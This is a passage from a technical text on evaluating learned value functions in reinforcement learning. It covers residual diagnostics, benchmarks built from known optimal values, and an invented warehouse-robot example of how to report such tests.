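The repair that reduced the value error most hardly changed the calibration error, and the one that nearly halved the calibration error reduced the value error by only 8% (last two rows). A falling calibration error therefore shows that one kind of fault has shrunk, but not how much the values have improved.

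A test on recorded data from Hopper, one of the simulated walking tasks, supports the same conclusion. Repairing the Q-functions of eleven policies reduced their calibration error by 23% but reduced the error in predicting the policies' returns by only 2%.

### Testing the test on problems with known values

These simulations suggest trying a diagnostic on tasks where the truth is known before relying on it where the truth is unknown. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* describes how to construct such a task by first choosing the value function and policy that will be optimal for it.

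The paper works with costs, so lower values are better. The chosen pair is optimal if

cost + γ × expected value of the next state − value of the current state

is zero for the policy's action and never negative for any other action. For example, let the state be a number s with a chosen value of s², let an action move it to any other number, and let the chosen policy halve it. With γ = 0.9, the policy moves the robot from state 2, whose value is 4, to state 1, whose value is 1. The designer sets the cost of this step to 4 − 0.9 × 1 = 3.1. For any other move, the designer adds the squared distance from the recommended next state. Moving straight to 0 then costs 4 − 0 + 1 = 5 in total, which is worse than 4.

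Each published task comes with a record of the largest residual found, the region checked and the numerical tolerance, so others can repeat the check. The learning program never receives the solution. An evaluator can train many value functions on a task, compute the diagnostic for each from transitions alone, and compare it with the true value error. The comparison shows whether the diagnostic ranks the functions correctly and how large the value error can be when the diagnostic is small.

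The result applies to the real task only if the constructed task resembles it in discount factor, noise, episode length and coverage. Designing the task in continuous time can also distort the comparison, because the learner acts in a version divided into time steps, for which the chosen values are only approximately right. If the learner can't observe the full state, part of its apparent error comes from the missing information and is unavoidable.

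### Separating the residual from the value error

Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, uses a task of this kind to study learning from a fixed log with the help of data from related tasks. The state is a point in a square, there are four actions, and γ is 0.95. Guo chooses the optimal Q-function Q* and sets each reward to

r = Q*(s, a) − γ · max Q*(s′, a′) + noise.

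During training, Guo tracks four quantities, two of which require the true values.

| Quantity | What it compares | Requires true values |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman discrepancy, mean square | Learned values and a Bellman update estimated from 12 fresh transitions per state and action | No |
| Largest change between iterations | Learned values before and after an update | No |
| Continuation error, mean square | Next-state values used in training and the true best values, both multiplied by γ | Yes |
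| Largest value error on a grid | Learned values and Q* at 180 states with all four actions | Yes |

Training stops when the largest change is at most 0.015 or the changes start to grow. This rule uses only the changes, so it would also work on real data. The last two quantities show whether a small change or discrepancy meant that the values were accurate. This matters because the method deliberately lowers uncertain values in its targets, so a function could match those targets exactly and still lie below Q*.

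The way the rewards are constructed would make plain TD errors look too reliable. For Q*, the terms in the formula cancel, so the TD error is just the reward noise, whatever the next state. Every other function adds its own errors to this noise, so none can have a smaller expected squared TD error than Q*. In the earlier two-step episode, a wrong function did have a smaller one. An evaluator testing a diagnostic based on TD errors should instead let the reward depend only on the state and action.

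Guo also found that a lower value error can come with worse decisions. With 80 transitions per task, using data from selected related tasks reduced the mean squared value error by 20%, but the resulting policy chose slightly worse actions on average than the one trained without that data.

A separate check compared the returns of the learned and optimal policies over 80 steps. At γ = 0.95, the steps after step 80 have only 1.7% of the total weight. With 30 transitions per task, the learned policy lost an average of 0.065 per decision, which adds up to 1.28 over 80 discounted steps. The measured difference in returns was 1.24. With 170 transitions, the calculated difference was 0.178, compared with a measured 0.176. This agreement suggests that the per-decision losses and the returns were computed correctly.

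### A report for an invented case

A report should let readers repeat the test and see which claim each figure supports. Suppose a warehouse robot drives near the edge of a loading dock. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and a fall brings a penalty of 20 and ends the episode. The operator wants to use the learned values as forecasts of return and can accept an error of up to 5.

| Item | Invented case | What it supports |
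|---|---|---|
| Equation and discount factor | Fixed-policy equation, γ = 0.99 | The values are forecasts for this policy only |
| Next action and endings | The policy's own action. Falls are real endings, and time limits are not | The backup matches the task |
| Noise | Average of 400 simulated next states per test, remaining standard deviation 0.01 | Single residuals below about 0.02 may be noise |
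| Test transitions | One from each of 10,000 new runs, stopped after each step with probability 0.01 | Results apply to discounted visits from the usual starts |
| Tolerance | 0.05, set in advance as (1 − γ) × 5 | If all states and actions passed, no value error could exceed 5 |
| Satisfied fraction | 99.90%, 95% interval 99.82% to 99.95% | At most about 0.18% of visits violate the tolerance |
| Mean residual | Absolute 0.027, signed +0.019 | At the start, an estimated mean absolute value error of at most 2.7 and a mean signed error of +1.9 |
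| Quantiles | 99th percentile 0.03, 99.95th percentile 15 | Violations are rare but large |
| Sampled maximum | 18 | At least one value is wrong by 9 or more |
| Dangerous group | 3,000 independent tests within 1 m of the edge, 60 violations, all positive | Between 1.5% and 2.6% of such transitions violate the tolerance, all in the optimistic direction |
| Returns from the usual starts | 400 episodes of 1,000 steps. Predicted 42.0, observed 40.1, margin ±1.0 | Forecasts are 0.9 to 2.9 too high on average |
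| Returns from starts near the edge | 400 episodes of 1,000 steps. Predicted 38.0, observed 30.0, margin ±1.4 | Forecasts are 6.6 to 9.4 too high on average |

The operator can use the values to forecast average returns from the usual starts, but should not rely on the values near the edge, where the average error exceeds the permitted 5. A report with only the satisfied fraction and the mean residual would have supported using the values for the usual starts but given no reason to avoid them near the edge.

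The evaluator can also check the reported mean signed residual against the reported returns. Because the test transitions follow the policy's discounted visits, the mean signed residual divided by 1 − γ estimates the average value error at the start. Here the estimate is 0.019/0.01 = 1.9, the same as the difference between predicted and observed returns. If the two figures differed by more than their sampling errors, the evaluator should look for a fault in the test program, such as a time limit treated as a real ending, before drawing any conclusion about the value function.
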